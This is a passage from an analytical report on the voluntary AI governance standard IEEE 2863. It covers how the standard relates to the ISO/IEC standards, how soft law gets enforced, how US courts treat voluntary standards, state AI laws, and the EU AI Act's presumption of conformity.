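An auditor from a certification body checks whether the lender had risk criteria, applied them to the update, kept records and corrected the cause of any failure, but does not decide which version is fair. If the criteria covered only overall accuracy, the auditor could still object that the impact assessment had overlooked a group, but could not recommend another supplier. Under IEEE 2863 or ISO/IEC 38507, an internal auditor could compare the managers' actions with the board's own policy, but the lender would not receive a certificate.

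### Do they complement or duplicate one another?

The best argument that they complement one another is that the lender has to both choose the five-point limit and make sure that every update meets it. ISO/IEC 38507 helps a board with the first job and ISO/IEC 42001 helps managers with the second, which is why the notes in one refer to the other. Neither helps much when two ideas of fairness conflict, at least compared with a document that has case studies on such tensions.

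IEEE 2863 and ISO/IEC 38507 give recommendations to the same people on the same subject. Both cover accountability, oversight, and the development and use of AI. Several IEEE 2863 processes, including auditing, life cycle oversight and supplier management, also have close counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001. For a firm of 20 people whose directors also run the business, the distinction between advice for boards and requirements for managers hardly matters, and using all three documents would mostly mean more reading. The directors might also have to reconcile two sets of definitions, since the ISO/IEC documents share one that IEEE 2863 may not follow.

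A clause-by-clause mapping would show how much of IEEE 2863 is new, but no published mapping that includes it has been found. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes several mappings for its voluntary AI risk framework, including one for ISO/IEC 42001 in its *Crosswalk Documents*.

Even a good mapping shows only that two documents cover related topics. For example, NIST pairs its aim of retiring AI systems safely with a control on operating and monitoring them, but an organization could operate and monitor its systems well while neglecting their safe retirement. Commercial mappings can be much less informative. The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 38500:2024 vs ISO/IEC 42001:2023* reports 100% coverage, although ISO/IEC 38500 gives boards guidance on IT in general and ISO/IEC 42001 sets detailed requirements for managing AI.

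From the public evidence, IEEE 2863 appears to complement ISO/IEC 42001 but largely duplicate the purpose of ISO/IEC 38507. It is probably more detailed than ISO/IEC 38507, at 77 pages against fewer than 40, and its case studies are the most likely reason for a board that already uses ISO/IEC 38507 to buy it. A board that has neither IEEE 2863 nor ISO/IEC 38507 could reasonably start with either one. Whichever of the two its board prefers, the lender will still need ISO/IEC 42001 if its customers want a certificate.

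## What could lead organizations to follow it

IEEE 2863 is voluntary and has no known certificate, so any pressure to follow it has to come from parties that already have power over the organization, such as its insurer, customers or a court.

### Indirect enforcement

A year before the IEEE 2863 project began, Gary Marchant, who chairs its working group, expected AI to face only piecemeal regulation in the short term, with soft law filling the gap. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) argued that AI develops faster than regulators can write rules for it, which he called the "pacing problem". It also cuts across industries and agencies, and governments that compete with one another are reluctant to slow it down. His forecast has held up better in the United States than in the European Union, which adopted its broad AI Act in June 2024.

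Marchant concedes that soft law's great weakness is that nobody has to comply, but lists people who can enforce it indirectly:

- A board can give a committee of directors the job of checking that the company keeps to a code it has adopted.
- Certification bodies can confirm that a company follows a code, and business partners can insist on the certificate.
- Insurers can make risk management a condition of liability cover, as some did for nanotechnology.
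- Funders and academic journals can refuse money or publication to researchers who don't comply.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it.
- Courts can treat a departure from a standard as evidence of carelessness.

Several of these routes are weak for IEEE 2863. Its advice is addressed to boards, so a board that enforces it is overseeing its own conduct. An insurer or a customer can ask whether a company follows it, but without a certificate they would have to examine the company's records. The FTC can act only once a company has made a public promise, and a promise to "consider" some principles is hard to prove false. A company that announces yearly audits and never carries them out is much more exposed to FTC action.

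### The study of 634 programs

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a colleague at Arizona State University, later examined how many soft law programs for AI had any means of enforcement. They did a scoping review, which maps what exists without judging how well it works. According to *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the project, they included programs that fit the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI, and existed by the end of 2019. They found 634 programs and sorted them by 14 characteristics and 93 themes and sub-themes. They focused on material in English and used Google Translate for the rest, so they probably missed more programs in other languages.

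Gutierrez and Marchant's *How soft law is used in AI governance* (Brookings) reports that about 90% of the programs dated from 2017 to 2019. Gutierrez gave the period as 2016 to 2019 in a Carnegie Council interview, *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021). The written dates are probably safer to use.

About 30% of the 634 programs, or roughly 190, publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. In the interview, Marchant rounded this up to "about a third" and added that the mechanisms were not equally effective. The figure is also weak evidence about standards in particular, because only 60 of the programs were standards. More than half were recommendations or strategies, and another quarter were statements of principles.

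The researchers divided the mechanisms into actions, which they call levers, and the people who carry them out, which they call roles.

| | Inside the organization | Outside the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, procedures, commitments, indicators and a budget | Verification by a third party, and leverage over others such as suppliers |
| Roles | Champions, dedicated units, committees and committed executives | Independent committees |

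IEEE 2863 does fairly well on this scheme. Ethics oversight usually needs a committee, life cycle oversight needs procedures and indicators, and value chain management uses leverage over suppliers. Adopting the document would therefore give an organization much of what it needs to carry it out, but the organization would still need a reason to adopt it.

Gutierrez named three reasons in the interview, drawn from the history of soft law in other technologies. Organizations may comply because a government has stated its expectations and will legislate if they don't. They may want to avoid government regulation altogether, as the video game industry did when it created its own ratings system to avoid mandatory labels. Or they may expect a direct benefit, such as a better reputation or protection in court. The third reason is the most plausible for IEEE 2863, because IEEE cannot legislate and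 one voluntary document for boards is unlikely to dissuade legislators who have already started to regulate AI.

### Speed, vagueness and access

Marchant's main argument for soft law in the interview was that it is "so quick to adopt". IEEE 2863 is a poor example, since more than six years passed between its authorization and approval. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 14 months after the IEEE project began, and the EU adopted it almost two years before IEEE approved IEEE 2863. The subject doesn't fully explain the delay, because the joint working group behind ISO/IEC 38507, which also deals with AI governance, finished in less than three and a half years.

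IEEE's procedure is arguably slow for good reasons. Limits on each interest group, a public review and written answers to objections take time, but they distinguish a consensus standard from principles that a company writes for itself. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defends private standards as the best available way to govern AI, but acknowledges that accountability often slows the process. IEEE can revise a published standard without waiting for a legislature, but each revision needs its own project and ballot, and IEEE allows a standard to go ten years without a revision. The claim of speed fits company principles and codes of conduct much better than IEEE 2863.

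Marchant also admits that soft law is often too vague to measure compliance against. Mueller and Yoo answer that standards differ from ethical principles by translating them into measures people can check. Judging from the summary, IEEE 2863 does this only in part. A board could truthfully report that it had considered the listed principles after discussing them for only ten minutes. The processes are easier to check. For example, an auditor could check whether a hospital has a plan for switching off its triage tool. Some generality is useful, because detailed specifications become obsolete sooner.

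Vague commitments make it easier for a company to engage in "ethics washing", which means using a code to persuade regulators and the public that it is dealing with a problem while changing very little. Marchant accepts that this happens, and Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) urge organizations not to spend resources on programs that nobody intends to enforce. A company could make its use of IEEE 2863 more credible by publishing how its board ranked the principles, which processes it rejected and what its auditors found, though the summary contains no such recommendation.

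Paid access makes such claims harder to check. The approved draft costs 102 US dollars, a trivial amount for a company buying AI but not for a patient or job applicant who wants to know what the company has agreed to. Ronen Avraham points out in a 2026 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, that price and copyright can also make it surprisingly difficult to put a standard before a jury. Sales help pay for standards work, but IEEE already offers some standards free through its GET program and could add this one.

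*A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) warns that participation fees can exclude public bodies and civil society groups from standard-setting and so damage a standard's legitimacy. IEEE's ballot fee for non-members could have this effect, but IEEE's public pages don't show whether it did for IEEE 2863.

### Voluntary standards in court

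Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. *Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) reviews US case law on private standards and negligence in order to apply it to self-driving cars. It reports that courts generally let a defendant cite compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, and let a claimant cite non-compliance as evidence of negligence, though neither normally settles the case. In 1973, for example, the Iowa Supreme Court treated the violation of a private safety code as evidence of negligence, but not as negligence in itself.

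The use of "should" throughout IEEE 2863 would probably not prevent a court from accepting it as evidence of the standard of care. In a 2012 case about an accident on a cruise ship walkway, a federal court in Florida accepted that "advisory guidelines and recommendations" can be used this way.

Courts tend to give more weight to standards from recognized bodies, and Marchant names IEEE among them. They give less weight to standards that the industry has not widely accepted, which puts a new document without an established following at a disadvantage. They may also exclude a standard that doesn't address the risk in question.

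The risk of lawsuits could lead organizations to follow IEEE 2863. Suppose a hospital's triage tool ranks a patient too low, the patient dies and the family sues. Nurses had noticed similar errors that night, but nobody knew who was allowed to switch the tool off. The family's expert could cite IEEE 2863, which includes incident response among its processes, as evidence of what a careful board arranges. The hospital's lawyers would reply that the document is new, that hospitals don't generally follow it, and that it only recommends that boards consider the processes. If the hospital had followed it, its lawyers would cite it and produce the board's records. The family could still win by showing that the board had known about the errors and done too little.

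Compliance helps a defendant more against punitive damages, which courts award to punish reckless or malicious conduct. Most states treat compliance with industry standards as evidence against awarding them. But courts have allowed punitive damages against companies that met the standards but resisted safer designs to save money, or that knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

Commentators disagree about how much legal protection a company gains by following a standard. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, suggests that following a widely adopted standard can be decisive in most AI cases under strict liability, where a company is liable for a defective product however careful it was. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, are much more cautious. They surveyed reported court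 decisions and found that compliance almost never settles a case and that non-compliance rarely does so by itself. They expect AI standards to serve mainly as evidence, for instance as reference points for judging a company's governance practices, because the standards have appeared before engineers have settled norms or much experience of accidents. Their conclusion is better supported than Fryc's, so a board shouldn't treat IEEE 2863 as legal protection.

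This case law is American. The EU considered special liability rules for AI but abandoned the proposed directive in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes. The directive would have defined the duty of care as a standard of conduct set by national or EU law, so a private document such as IEEE 2863 could not have set that duty by itself.

### Voluntary standards in legislation

Statutes can give a voluntary framework a more definite legal effect than courts usually do. Fryc describes five US state laws that refer to outside frameworks or standards.

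| State | Role of outside frameworks |
|---|---|
| Colorado | The original AI Act required organizations using covered AI systems to align their risk management with a recognized framework, and offered a legal defence for following one |
| Texas | Developers and users of AI have a legal defence if they comply with a recognized framework |
| California | Developers of the most advanced models must disclose whether and how far they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices |
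| New York | Developers must disclose how they handle outside standards |
| Montana | Organizations using AI in critical infrastructure need a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account |

In Fryc's account, none of these laws names IEEE 2863. Colorado's original act named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and Texas's names the NIST framework. Both also accept another "nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework for AI. IEEE 2863 might qualify, but a company would have to show that a new document is already "recognized" and that advice to boards counts as a risk management framework. Relying on a framework that the law names would be safer. Colorado's provisions are also uncertain, because a state working group proposed a revision that omits the references to outside standards.

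The disclosure laws are easier to satisfy. A developer in California could simply state that its board uses IEEE 2863, which would be a public commitment that others could hold it to.

Bills introduced in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect AI developers from some product liability claims if, among other things, they test and audit their systems in line with "industry best practices" and report the results of red teaming. A New York bill would let the state's attorney general designate acceptable standards. IEEE 2863 could matter under either approach, but only if a court or an official chose to rely on it.

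In *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant also argues for laws of this kind, proposing that states protect AI systems from liability if they conform to recognized, comprehensive risk management standards. Marchant chairs an IEEE working group, as *Swords and Shields* discloses, and so has an interest in the success of such standards. Hadfield and Clark (2026) object in *Regulatory Markets* that if governments rely too heavily on industry for standards, private actors end up making value judgments that belong to democratically accountable bodies. The objection applies strongly to IEEE 2863, which lets each organization's board decide how to rank safety, privacy and other principles.

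The EU's AI Act uses standards more restrictively. If a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity". A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the European Commission's request, and the presumption begins once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing these standards for the Act. IEEE is not a European standards body under EU law, so following IEEE 2863 creates no presumption. CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not create one by itself either.

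### Adoption and effects

IEEE lists no adopters on its page for the document. That isn't surprising six months after approval, and an organization could also use the document internally without announcing it. Government buyers could create demand by writing it into contracts, since US law already requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. But that requirement applies to technical standards in general, not to IEEE 2863 specifically.

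IEEE could also create demand by offering certification. Its existing AI program, CertifAIEd, certifies professionals and AI systems. IEEE says the program is based on an ethical framework covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These subjects overlap with the principles in IEEE 2863, but IEEE doesn't describe the program as based on that document, and a CertifAIEd mark is not evidence that a company's board follows it. To certify boards, IEEE would first have to turn recommendations to "consider" something into criteria that an assessor could check.

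There is little evidence about the effects of governance standards. Gutierrez and Marchant counted the mechanisms mentioned in programs but didn't measure whether anyone's behavior changed. Hurwitz and Lu studied what courts do with standards after something has gone wrong. The Conference Board survey that Morrison summarizes relied on executives' answers about their own companies, and can't separate the effect of a standard from the effects of laws, customers or a cautious chief executive. None of this work measures the effect of IEEE 2863, and most of it predates the document's approval.

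Experience with other technologies is not very encouraging. Marchant described the record of soft law in the life sciences, nanotechnology and information technology as "really mixed", with some successes and many failures. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison because engineers have written several detailed safety standards for them. Experts from the manufacturers helped draft those standards, and the companies have publicly praised them. But according to Marchant, as of mid-2025 no manufacturer had publicly committed to conform to any of them. Companies adopt a standard for plugs or wireless signals because otherwise their products won't work with other companies' products. Following a safety or governance standard costs money and adds legal responsibility, and a company that ignores it can still sell its product.
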